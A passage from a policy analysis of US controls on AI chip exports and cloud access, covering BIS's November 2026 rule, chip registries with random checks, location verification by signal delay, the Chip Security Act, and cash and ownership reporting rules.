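Law firms differ slightly on how to count computing power toward the limit. WilmerHale's summary counts the combined access of companies from the listed countries at a data centre. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to computing power for "a" company, which could mean that each company is counted separately. If ten unrelated Chinese customers rent 80 H100s each, the data centre is over the limit on the first reading and far below it on the second.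 Morrison Foerster and A&O Shearman also use the plural "companies", but they are paraphrasing the rule, so operators would be wise to ask BIS before relying on either reading.

Nobody adds up what one company rents from unrelated data centres. Three operators could each provide 500 H100s to the same Chinese customer, and none would have a reason to know about the other rentals. GPUs spread out this way are poorly suited to one large training run, but they work well for running finished models or for several smaller projects.

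An older control may catch some of these smaller arrangements. BIS now maintains that, since 2023, suppliers have needed a licence if a Chinese company would remotely use more than half of a data centre's total computing power. Because the threshold is a share, even a data centre with 100 H100s could exceed it by renting 60 of them to one Chinese customer.

The new rule probably does not apply to the proxy services that resell Claude in China. Their own relays need very little computing power, and the rule does not cover chips in American data centres, no matter who rents them.

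### What the supplier takes on trust

If Super Micro wants to sell servers to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, it deals with the data centre's operator. The operator has its own customers, and one of them may be training a model for somebody else. Super Micro has to use documents from the operator to assess both the operator's relationship with that customer and the customer's relationship with the third party.

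The operator measures how much each account uses because it bills for that use. This usage log is a better item record than the serial numbers and delivery addresses in the smuggling cases, since it is updated every hour. But the log identifies only the account, while the rule depends on who owns the company behind it and sometimes on that company's own clients. Operators may be unable to find this out. Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that existing contracts may not give operators the information they now need about their customers' customers.

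The presumption about silence also applies only when information is missing, so an operator who admits that he can't identify a customer's ultimate parent may lose his shipment of servers, while one who submits a false ownership chart may get his. In the Keelung case, Feihu allegedly got its servers approved with a price quotation in place of a lease. If people on the selling side want the deal to go ahead, a rule that requires more paperwork may add documents without improving the screening.

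Written answers still have some value, because a supplier that has to ask can't plead ignorance so easily and prosecutors can use an operator's written lies against it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS expects suppliers to keep these records as well as obtain them. The records should help investigators who already have a suspect more than they help a supplier decide whether to ship.

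BIS had relied on buyers' own checks before. A January 2026 rule published in the Federal Register made exports of H200-class chips to China conditional on the recipient rigorously screening its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. American inspectors have even less chance of checking that screening in China.

### Payment in the two rules

| | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
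| Who has to ask | American cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Suppliers of chips and servers, through the data centres they sell to |
| Which customers matter | All foreign customers | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the listed countries, and customers working for them |
| Minimum size | None for identification | More than 12 million TPP |
| Payment | Means and source | Not among the checks that lawyers describe |
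| Data centres in the United States | Included | Outside the rule |
| Status | Proposed | In force |

The checks that lawyers describe for the November rule cover who the customer is, who owns it and how much computing power it gets. Payment can come up indirectly, because suppliers that ship without a licence must tell recipients to follow BIS's general know-your-customer guidance, which lists an offer of cash for a very expensive item as a red flag. A data centre might reasonably be equally suspicious of a customer who pays a seven-figure bill in stablecoins. But following this guidance is a much weaker duty than recording every customer's account number or wallet address.

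BIS had good reason to concentrate on ownership. Payment records kept under the 2024 proposal would not expose a front company that pays from its own account. A Chinese technology group that rents GPUs openly through its Singaporean subsidiary has no need to hide its payments, and an ownership check identifies the group however the subsidiary pays.

Ownership checks are much less useful when the end user owns no part of the customer. A company in Kuala Lumpur with two local shareholders might rent 1,000 H100s on behalf of a laboratory in Hangzhou. The rules cover this because the computing power is for a Chinese company, but the connection might appear only in the payments, not in the share register. If a young company with no other business receives money from Hangzhou just before each of its bills is due, its bank can see the connection. The data centre can also see it if the laboratory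 pays the bills directly. Payments led back to China in several of the smuggling cases. BIS could close much of this gap at little expense by asking data centres to note whether a third party pays a large customer's bills, and from which country.

A wallet address does not name anyone, so the proposal's payment data would be most useful when combined with identity records, for example to show that 50 customers with different passports pay from the same wallet. Anthropic linked fraudulent Claude accounts partly through internet addresses and payment patterns, and under the proposal every American cloud company would keep both kinds of data.

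### Privacy, cost and foreign competition

The 2024 proposal is more open to privacy objections because it applies however little a customer rents. A provider would have to question every customer, including Americans, to find out which ones are foreign. It would then hold identity details and a log of IP addresses even for a foreign student who rented one GPU for an afternoon. Some providers would store this data insecurely. A leak would put dissidents and journalists at more risk than hackers, who will probably have used someone else's name.

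Card-paying customers already disclose much of this information, so for them the proposal would mostly standardise what hosts keep. It would require far more disclosure from people who pay in cryptocurrency for privacy. Egan and Heim's threshold would protect nearly all of them, since hardly any private person rents enough GPUs to train an advanced model. But the proposal also had to serve the older order on hacking, and a threshold suited to AI would defeat that original purpose because a hacker may need only one server. Commerce could have avoided much of the privacy problem by writing a separate rule for each aim.

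The November rule requires much less of individuals, because it concerns companies and large amounts of computing power. It can still affect small customers if the use of all Chinese customers counts together. A data centre with several thousand H100s would then have to screen a customer who rents only ten, because those ten might push it over the limit. A data centre with fewer than 758 H100s and no linked sites can't exceed the limit, so it only has to apply the older test of who uses more than half.

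The cost would also be harder for small hosts to bear. A large cloud company has lawyers and identity-checking software, and can spread the expense over millions of customers, which a host with three employees can't do. The proposal would let small providers use simpler procedures, and companies with approved programmes to deter abuse could apply for an exemption. Exempting all small hosts would make it harder to catch hackers, because some of those hosts require only a funded wallet from their customers. Such an exemption would matter very little for the purpose of the November rule.

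American providers can also object that identification rules drive customers abroad. Under the 2024 proposal, a customer who disliked the questions could move to a foreign host that doesn't resell American services. The objection is strong because switching hosts online is easy, and the customers with the most to hide would be the most eager to leave. Egan and Heim recognised the problem and wanted other governments to adopt matching rules.

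The November rule is harder to escape this way because it is tied to the supply of chips. A host in Jakarta or Frankfurt that wants Nvidia's next generation has to answer its supplier's questions. Customers could avoid the rule by using data centres with Chinese chips, or ones inside the United States. A Chinese company that rents 2,000 H100s in Virginia is outside the November rule, and the proposal that would require the host to identify it is not in force. The host is still subject to American sanctions and may ask questions for its own reasons.

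False documents and borrowed identities, which appeared in the chip and Claude cases, are a problem for both approaches, but a larger customer has more to fake. A person can pass a selfie check in minutes, while a company that spends millions of dollars on GPUs should have staff, a product, investors and a history of paying taxes. A data centre that checks for these things has a fair chance of noticing if they are missing, but better forms won't ensure that it checks.

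### Does BIS have the power to regulate a service?

BIS told cloud companies in a January 2009 advisory opinion that selling computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user, and it reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The 2024 proposal avoided this problem by relying on the president's emergency economic powers instead of the export-control law.

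The Remote Access Security Act would change export-control law to let the government control access to chips and other technology through the cloud. The House passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026), but it had not become law when BIS issued its rule. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. WilmerHale's lawyers point out that BIS had argued for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. A company that challenged the rule in court would surely quote those arguments.

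BIS can reply that it is still regulating chips, because the licence requirement applies to the shipment of a server and export rules have long depended on what the recipient will do with the goods. This argument is persuasive for a server still in the supplier's warehouse, but less so for a Malaysian operator whose chips arrived lawfully in 2024 and have not moved since. If that operator signs a Chinese customer, only the service changes, and BIS has to call that change a "transfer" to regulate it. WilmerHale adds that BIS has not identified which existing prohibition the licences for current services would lift.

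BIS's weakest claim is that renting most of a data centre to a Chinese company has required a licence since 2023. It says companies that broke this requirement should report themselves. Many of these companies had relied on BIS's earlier advice and on its statements in 2025 about which restrictions it would not enforce. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions about these earlier deals "contestable".

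A court may never have to decide whether BIS has exceeded its powers, because many operators will probably apply for a licence or drop their largest Chinese customers even if their lawyers think it has. An operator that ignores the 90-day deadline faces future export restrictions, and a data centre that can't buy new Nvidia chips will lose customers to one that can.

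## Registering and locating AI chips

Some proposals would track the chips themselves. A buyer can hide its identity by using a front company to pay by bank transfer, and a data centre can give its supplier a false ownership chart, but neither changes where the chips are. Tracking the chips would also work the same way whether the buyer paid by wire, in stablecoins or in cash.

### A registry with random checks

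Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed a registry of exported chips in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They wrote that BIS has no reliable way of knowing where exported chips are supposed to be, but could collect this information by requiring exporters to report their chips in return for licences it would normally approve. The registry would list each chip's ID and owner. After the first sale, someone, presumably the owner, would have to report if a chip was resold, destroyed or lost.

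Every two weeks, BIS would pick chip IDs at random and tell the owners to present those chips at short notice. The cheapest method would be to mail the chip to the nearest of about 30 American commercial offices abroad. Staff there would compare the ID, look for tampering, use the parcel's receipts to check where it was sent from, and return the chip within a day or two. The plan relies on the deadline being too short for anyone to bring a chip back from China unnoticed. An owner who failed to send the chip could face an investigation, a visit, or a temporary ban on buying chips.

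*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to detect whether anyone is training a large model in breach of agreed rules. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on, and inspectors would examine a random sample of a developer's chips. A developer could evade this by training on chips the inspectors didn't know about, so Shavit proposes that the countries that produce chips account for every one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes a worldwide chip registry in a plan for pausing dangerous training runs. Both schemes would also need to cover chips inside the United States, which an export registry leaves out.

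### How many checks are enough?

Suppose a fraction f of the registered chips is missing. A randomly chosen chip is in its place with probability 1 − f, so n checks all find their chips with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one gap is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the registered chips are missing, 59 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, because the chance that all 59 are present is 0.95⁵⁹, or a little under 0.05. Fifty-nine checks work about as well for a registry of ten million chips as for one of ten thousand, as long as the same share is missing.

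| Share missing | Missing chips in a registry of 1 million | Checks for a 95 percent chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 29,956 |

CNAS aimed for 90 percent confidence of detecting 10,000 missing chips among a million, which takes about 229 checks, or about 460 a year if repeated every six months. It estimated that 500 checks a year would cost about $10.9 million, nearly all of it for staff and equipment that BIS would need however many checks it made, so 5,000 checks would cost only about $0.9 million more. Inspections would barely disrupt data centres, which would have to pull about one chip in 2,000 each year, compared with about 100 in 2,000 that fail and need replacing.

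Random checks are much less likely to catch small smugglers than large ones. If the 400 A100s in the Janford case had been the only chips missing from a registry of a million, 500 checks would have had an 18 percent chance of finding at least one. For 2,400 chips, the number in Hao Global's order from Lenovo, the chance would have been 70 percent. The designers accept this because the uses that worry them most need thousands of chips running for weeks, according to ChinaTalk's *How to enforce the chip ban*.

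A gap gives BIS a reason to look more closely at an owner, but it doesn't prove smuggling, since owners lose track of equipment and forget to file reports.

### When the label is on the wrong machine

The formula holds only if an inspector can tell whether the registered chip is there. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly prevented this by using dummy servers and transferring serial-number stickers. If inspectors recognise a replica with probability d, the chance of finding a gap falls to 1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ, which is zero if they never recognise one. With 5 percent of the chips missing and inspectors who spot one replica in ten, 59 checks have a 26 percent chance of finding a gap, instead of 95 percent.

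Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works, examine the stickers for tampering and check the credentials of the people who meet them. One of the Super Micro defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Inspectors also need an up-to-date list of what should be in the building. BIS's export filings give totals of past shipments, and its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Only data centres in a special approval programme have to keep such logs and report to BIS twice a year.

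Giving each chip a cryptographic identity would make replicas much less useful. Modern GPUs already have such a feature, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Typically, the manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip and keeps a matching public key. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the inspector checks the signature with the public key. A dummy server would fail this check because it has no secret key, and relabeling a chip wouldn't change its key. The key can't easily be separated from the chip, unlike the paper certificate that travels with a parcel of rough diamonds.

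Registration would also help with investigating cash sales. If investigators obtained an H100 that someone had bought with cash in Shenzhen, they could use its signature to identify the last registered owner.

A valid signature proves that the genuine chip responded, but not where it is. A replica in Malaysia could forward the inspector's query to the real chip in China and pass back the response. To rule this out, the inspector has to connect directly to the chip or measure how long the response takes.

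### Locating a chip by the delay

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server sends a chip a question and gets the signed answer one millisecond later, the chip can be no more than 150 kilometres away, since the signal had to go there and back.

Suppose a chip is registered in Johor, across the water from Singapore, and a trusted server in Singapore gets its reply in five milliseconds. The chip must be within 750 kilometres of the server. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) rates this method harder to fool than GPS, because the server measures the delay itself instead of relying on a position reported by the equipment.

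A slow reply is harder to interpret than a fast one, which can rule out China. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, cables take detours and networks get congested, so a chip in Johor might also take 13 milliseconds to reply. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests combining the delays from several servers with past measurements to estimate the most likely region, but a slow reply still can't prove that the chip is in China.

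*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the method as relatively imprecise. Nvidia has told Reuters that its tool can identify the country a chip is in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). That would show that a chip has left Malaysia, but not that it has moved from one Malaysian company to another. Location is harder to verify in countries that border China. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the border, so a server there could rule out China by the speed of light alone only if the chip's reply arrived in under a millisecond.

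*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that the system would cost under $1 million over several years, using a few dozen trusted servers around the world.

Forwarding a question takes time, so a relay can make a chip look farther away but never closer, provided nobody has extracted the chip's secret key. However, allowing for ordinary internet delays creates a weakness. If honest chips in Johor often take 20 milliseconds to reply, BIS has to accept that response time, even though a well-connected chip in southern China could also reply that quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats networks built to fake locations on a large scale as a theoretical concern so far.

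**Offline chips.** A chip can't respond to a location check while it is in a crate. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the method has limited value during shipping and warehousing, and Transformer reports that smuggling typically happens in transit. A registry could partly fill this gap by setting a deadline for each chip to report from its new location. If a chip misses the deadline, BIS will know that something may be wrong but not where the chip went. The same applies to a smuggled chip that its new owner never connects to the internet.

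In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that Nvidia planned to offer its location feature first on its Blackwell chips and was still looking for ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations. The H100s, H200s and A100s in the American smuggling cases belong to those older generations. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, so the hardware may not be the obstacle, but someone still has to install the software. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips that governments might be unable to upgrade or even find.

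### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored a House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the House version on 26 March 2026 by a vote of 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The Super Micro indictment a week earlier had made the bill more urgent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

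The bill became considerably more flexible after its introduction. The table compares the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Cotton introduced it, with the version Huizenga offered for the annual defence bill in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring protection on exported chips | 180 days after the act becomes law | One year |
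| What counts as protection | Location verification | Signal timing, on-site audits, statements from reliable companies that control the chips, or other methods Commerce accepts |
| Record of each chip's location and end user | Commerce may keep one | Commerce may keep one |
| Who can be made to supply data for the record | Licence holders | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or exporting the chips |
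| Reports of problems | Licence holders must report credible signs of diversion or tampering | Commerce may require reports when a check fails |
| Waiver | None | Commerce may waive the rules under certain conditions, including an undue burden on American competitiveness |

Neither version requires Commerce to keep a registry. Under the House amendment, Commerce could accept regular audits from a data centre without putting its chips on a central list.

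Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits in the committee's version are "periodic" and need not be random. Rehman is a blogger who admits having no legal experience, but the objection is sound. The sampling formula works only if owners can't predict which chips inspectors will choose, and an owner who knows the audit date can prepare the site. Commerce could make the audits random when it writes the detailed rules, because the House amendment does not prevent it from doing so.

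On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to put the act in the final defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. Eastland reported this in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources who said the act had changed very little. The final text was not yet public, so its details may differ from the House amendment. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for the past half century.

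### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, initially as an optional tool for customers who wanted to monitor their GPUs. Customers install the software, which estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool at some foreign "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI computing, so that BIS could audit which chips they have and where. It also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. The tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Even if all of those were abroad, they would be only about a tenth of the million controlled chips that CNAS thought American companies had exported by 2023.

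Nvidia has not disclosed what happens to a customer that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The requirement may also miss some of the most important buyers. Feihu, the nominal buyer in the Keelung case, was a server dealer that claimed it would use the machines itself, so a rule for neoclouds might not have applied to it.

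### Objections from the industry

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) quotes the phrase approvingly. But according to Infobae, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him that the company could comply, though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

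Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence than Foster's recollection. The company can hardly claim that locating chips is impossible while it sells software that does it. It is fairer to call the method "untested", because software that works for customers who want to monitor their own machines may not work against a customer who is trying to cheat.

In October, Nvidia also argued that the known diversion was negligible beside the computing power China already has. But the size of the whole trade can't be judged from the known cases. Random checks of a registry would help to estimate it.

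A more serious objection is that customers may prefer chips that nobody tracks. The former congressman who wrote the Townhall article voted in 1998 to regulate commercial satellites as strictly as weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American rules. He fears that Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, will benefit in the same way. The comparison exaggerates the burden of the House amendment, since answering a signal is much less trouble than getting an arms-export licence for every sale. But his point about trust holds even if there is little paperwork, because a Gulf government might reasonably dislike Washington knowing where all its chips are.

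### Beijing's suspicion of backdoors

China's main cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as backdoors, hidden ways for Americans to get into Chinese systems. TRT World reports that Nvidia denies this and that security specialists say engineers can build location checks without weakening the chip or exposing customers' data. A server can measure the delay using only a signed reply from the chip, without access to what the chip is working on or the ability to switch it off.

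The House amendment does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, which would disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would restrict it outside an approved area. It also does not mandate hardware changes for location checks. It directs Commerce to prioritize reducing cybersecurity risks when considering later enhancements.

Chinese officials still have some reason to worry about what might follow. Cotton's original bill required Commerce to study ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. According to Infobae, Foster plans to propose a law next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before going online. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a similar idea, in which an extra processor on the chip needs regular signed permission from another party.

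Requiring chips to get remote permission to run would create a security risk that locating them by timing their replies does not. Anyone who stole the key that signs the permissions, or blocked their delivery, might be able to shut down data centres in many countries at once. Location software has smaller risks. It is one more program that can contain bugs, and a central list of where the world's best chips are would be valuable to spies and thieves.

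### Who is using a registered chip

A data centre in Johor could pass all these checks and still rent all its GPUs to a laboratory in Hangzhou. Commerce had to address such rentals in a separate November rule on data centres abroad.

Both versions of the Chip Security Act would let Commerce record each chip's "current end-user", but a rented GPU may have several users in a day. Commerce could list the data centre's operator as the user, which would not identify a laboratory renting the chip, or it could ask the operator for usage logs and customer files. Avellar and Grunewald propose separate audits of how much computing power cloud companies supply to their customers. They rate these audits as moderately effective and relatively intrusive.

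A registry has a similar weakness in identifying owners. It would have listed Company-1 as the holder of its Super Micro servers without showing who was paying the company. It would also do nothing about the resale of access to Claude in China, because the chips serving those customers have not moved.

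## Reporting large cash purchases

American tax law requires a business that receives more than $10,000 in cash to report who paid it. According to the IRS, the US tax agency, Congress created this rule in 1984 to track large cash transactions, deter money laundering and help with tax enforcement. The rule already covers American dealers who sell AI chips for cash. The evidence on whether such reports deter anyone comes from a related scheme for home purchases, and the two teams of economists who studied it reached opposite conclusions.

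### What the seller has to report

Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 8300* (2023), the seller has 15 days to file the form, which goes to both the IRS and FinCEN. The seller must check a passport, driving licence or similar document and record its number, along with the buyer's name, address and specific occupation ("businessperson" is too vague). If the buyer is acting for someone else, the seller must also name that person or company. The form has a space for the goods and their serial number, so it can record the payment, the buyer's identity and the item in a sale that might otherwise leave no trace.

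Some buyers try to avoid a report by splitting a payment into parts that each stay below the threshold, which is called structuring. The IRS therefore treats all payments between the same buyer and seller within 24 hours as one. Payments further apart are also combined if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that they belong to a connected series, and the seller must add these up over 12 months. Structuring can lead to up to five years in prison. A seller who deliberately fails to file can face a penalty of at least $25,000.

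"Cash" includes foreign banknotes. It also includes cashier's cheques and money orders of $10,000 or less in retail sales of collectibles, expensive trips, or consumer products that cost more than $10,000 and should last at least a year. A server with eight GPUs is hard to class as a consumer product, so money orders for one would probably count only if the dealer knew the buyer was using them to avoid a report. Personal cheques and bank transfers never count.

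### A server sold for banknotes

The H100 servers that Greg Lui ordered in one of the smuggling cases cost roughly $281,000 each. A Los Angeles dealer who sold one for banknotes would have to file Form 8300. The dealer would also have to file for a single H100 sold at $23,000, the price per chip that Hao Global agreed to pay Lenovo.

The form would give investigators a name, but probably too late to stop the shipment. The dealer doesn't have to wait for a reply before handing over the server, which could be at sea before anyone reads the form. The form goes to tax and anti-money-laundering officials, but BIS is the agency that would recognise a suspicious chip order. FinCEN and BIS could ask chip dealers to use the form's comments section to enter the key term that banks use to flag export-control evasion.

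Form 8300 is also vulnerable to straw purchasers. A student who collects the server for someone else can show a genuine driving licence. The dealer will learn about the real buyer only if the student admits there is one or something looks wrong.

A Hong Kong dealer who sells the same server for cash in Hong Kong does not have to file Form 8300, because the IRS exempts transactions that occur entirely outside the United States. BIS's export rules still apply to the server, so the US government claims authority over the sale but gets no report of the payment. This is a large gap, since smuggled chips are most likely to be sold for cash after they leave the United States. The US government could hardly close it alone, because it would need Hong Kong's help to inspect a local dealer's books.

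### Do digital assets count as cash?

Congress voted in 2021 to treat digital assets, which include cryptocurrency, as cash under section 6050I, the part of the tax code behind Form 8300. In a 2024 announcement, the IRS told businesses not to count digital assets toward the $10,000 reporting threshold until the Treasury issued regulations. That announcement is still the most recent guidance, according to *Receive $10,000 in cash at your business?*, an undated guide from the accounting firm 415 Group.

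For now, a dealer in Los Angeles who accepts $281,000 in stablecoins for a server does not have to file the form, but may file one voluntarily if the sale looks suspicious.

### What happened when companies had to name their owners

Home sales are better than chip sales for testing such reporting, because county records show most purchases whether or not anyone reports them to FinCEN. A "cash" home purchase is one made without a mortgage, usually by cheque or bank transfer. If a company borrows to buy a home, the lender has to find out who owns the company. Until 2016, a company could avoid that check by paying the full price itself.

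FinCEN then issued geographic targeting orders, which are temporary rules for particular counties. They required title insurers, which protect buyers against defects in a property's ownership, to identify anyone who controlled more than a quarter of a company that bought a home without a mortgage. FinCEN reportedly chose these insurers because nearly every buyer uses one, according to Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi's *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property* (2022). The first orders took effect in March 2016 and applied to homes above $3 million in Manhattan and $1 million in Miami-Dade. They did not cover purchases made by wire transfer, which FinCEN added later. By November 2018, FinCEN had extended the orders to 22 counties and lowered the threshold to $300,000 in all of them.

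At first, the orders seemed to have a very large effect. *Anonymous Capital Flows and US Housing Markets* (Hundtofte and Rantala, 2018) used sales data from the property website Zillow. The two economists wrote in ProMarket (2018), an academic blog, that the weekly value of homes that companies bought without a mortgage fell by 66 percent after the first orders took effect, a drop equivalent to $45 billion a year. Purchases also declined outside the targeted counties, which the economists attributed to fear of further regulation.

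Collin and colleagues also used Zillow's data but found no clear effect.

| | Hundtofte and Rantala | Collin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sales covered | 17 states and Washington, DC | 289 counties in 33 states, 2015 to 2019 |
| How they identified companies | A buyer-type code in the data | Words in the buyer's name |
| Comparison | Before and after the first orders took effect | Targeted counties and counties not yet targeted |
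| Estimated change | 66 percent fall in value | About 4 percent fall in number, statistically indistinguishable from zero |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the later estimate runs from a fall of about 18 percent to a rise of about 12 percent. That is consistent with a modest effect, but not with a fall of two thirds. Collin and colleagues repeated the analysis in 144 ways, for example by changing the control variables or looking only at expensive homes. Four results were statistically significant, all from versions that included counties with very few sales.

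They also found that company purchases did fall in Manhattan and Miami-Dade after the first orders, but so did purchases by individuals with mortgages, which the orders should not have affected. A local slowdown in sales of expensive homes is therefore a more likely explanation than fear of FinCEN.

### Why the two studies disagree

Collin and colleagues think Hundtofte and Rantala probably misidentified which buyers were companies, and found little evidence of an effect after correcting this. Such an error could also explain two odd results in the earlier study. Company purchases fell even where no order applied, and cash purchases by other buyers rose. Both would appear in the data if Zillow's data suppliers had started to classify some companies as a different kind of buyer.

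The later study's method also has a weakness, because a comparison between counties would show no difference if the orders had deterred companies equally across the country. The corrected buyer types are therefore stronger evidence against a nationwide collapse than the county comparison is.

Collin and colleagues also checked for a form of structuring. If buyers feared being reported, some should have arranged prices just below the threshold, as New Yorkers did to avoid a 1 percent tax on homes that sold for $1 million or more. The researchers found no cluster of prices just below any of the five thresholds that FinCEN used at various times. They also found little sign that buyers had switched to trusts, which the orders did not cover.

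The researchers mainly blame weak enforcement. By August 2019 title insurers had filed 23,659 reports, but at least 26,415 purchases had qualified, not counting those in the Texas counties that lacked price data. FinCEN had examined only one of 29 title companies. Officials knew of no property that the government had seized by 2020 because of these reports, so a criminal had little reason to believe that either an honest or a false answer would lead to trouble.

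Alternatively, criminals may have made too few of the purchases for their departure to affect the totals. The researchers doubt this, partly because 37 percent of the reports involved someone a bank had already reported as suspicious. But banks report many innocent people to protect themselves, so this figure doesn't show how many buyers were criminals. The FBI's figure is more useful. Nearly 7 percent of the reports named a person or company connected with one of its ongoing cases, so the reports can help investigators even if they deter nobody.

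Disclosure has worked better in Britain. *The End of Londongrad* (2025) reports that new property purchases by companies from tax havens fell relative to those by other companies after foreign companies had to disclose their owners on a public register. The fall remained when the researchers left out the havens Russians favoured, so sanctions on Russia probably don't explain it. Some owners still kept their identities hidden. Buyers in Britain may have had more to fear because journalists can look up companies on the register, whereas only law enforcement could see the American reports.

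### A nationwide rule that lasted 18 days

On 1 March 2026, FinCEN replaced the county-by-county approach with a nationwide rule. It covered homes at any price that companies or trusts acquired without a mortgage, including gifts. The professional handling the sale had to complete a report with 111 fields, according to Mondaq's *What Is Going On With FinCEN's Residential Real Estate Rule?*

A federal court in Texas struck down FinCEN's residential real estate reporting rule on 19 March. The law lets FinCEN require reports of suspicious transactions, but the court found that the agency had not explained why every purchase the rule covered was suspicious, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Issues Updated FAQs Following Vacatur of Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule*. The government appealed on 11 May. Nobody has to file while the court's order stands, and FinCEN has promised not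 to demand the missing reports later if it wins. A judge in Florida had earlier upheld FinCEN's authority, according to Gibson Dunn's *FinCEN's Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule Vacated Nationwide*.

The Texas decision would also be a problem for a FinCEN rule requiring reports on every company that buys AI servers without a loan. Paying in full is normal for many businesses, so FinCEN would need a better explanation of why these sales are suspicious, or a new law. Form 8300 is less vulnerable to this kind of challenge because Congress itself required cash reporting.

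Investigators can't rely on a national register of company owners either. Congress passed a law to create one, but the Treasury severely curtailed it, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*.

### Europe's cash limit and the travel rule

From July 2027, the European Union will ban businesses from making or accepting cash payments above 10,000 euros, rather than only requiring them to report such payments. Linked payments count together toward the limit. A dealer in Frankfurt selling a server for more than that would have to refuse cash and ask for a bank transfer, which would leave a payment record before the server left the shop. Private sales between individuals are exempt.

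The same EU regulation will prohibit cryptocurrency firms from offering anonymous accounts, or accounts that conceal transactions through privacy coins such as Monero. It does not ban wallets that people control themselves, so a customer could still use one to pay a GPU host.

Banks and cryptocurrency firms must also pass on the names of the sender and recipient with a transfer, under what the industry calls the travel rule. The EU applies this to cryptocurrency transfers of any size between firms. In the United States, firms must collect and pass on such information for transfers of $3,000 or more, according to FinCEN. In 2020, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering the threshold to $250 for international transfers and stating explicitly that the rules cover cryptocurrency.

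They withdrew this proposal on 6 November 2026, according to The Block's *US Treasury walks back crypto surveillance 'travel rule' proposal* (2026). The existing $3,000 rule remains. FinCEN explained that more than five years had passed, the industry had changed and it wanted more public comment. Coin Center, a group that campaigns for cryptocurrency users, had objected that the lower threshold would expose more ordinary payments to "warrantless financial surveillance". The objection is serious because a $250 transfer abroad may just be money for a relative.

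FinCEN had withdrawn two other proposals a month earlier. One concerned mixers, services that pool many people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. FinCEN still believes criminals use mixers but accepted that its broad definition could discourage lawful activity, according to The Block's *Treasury withdraws crypto mixing rule* (2026).

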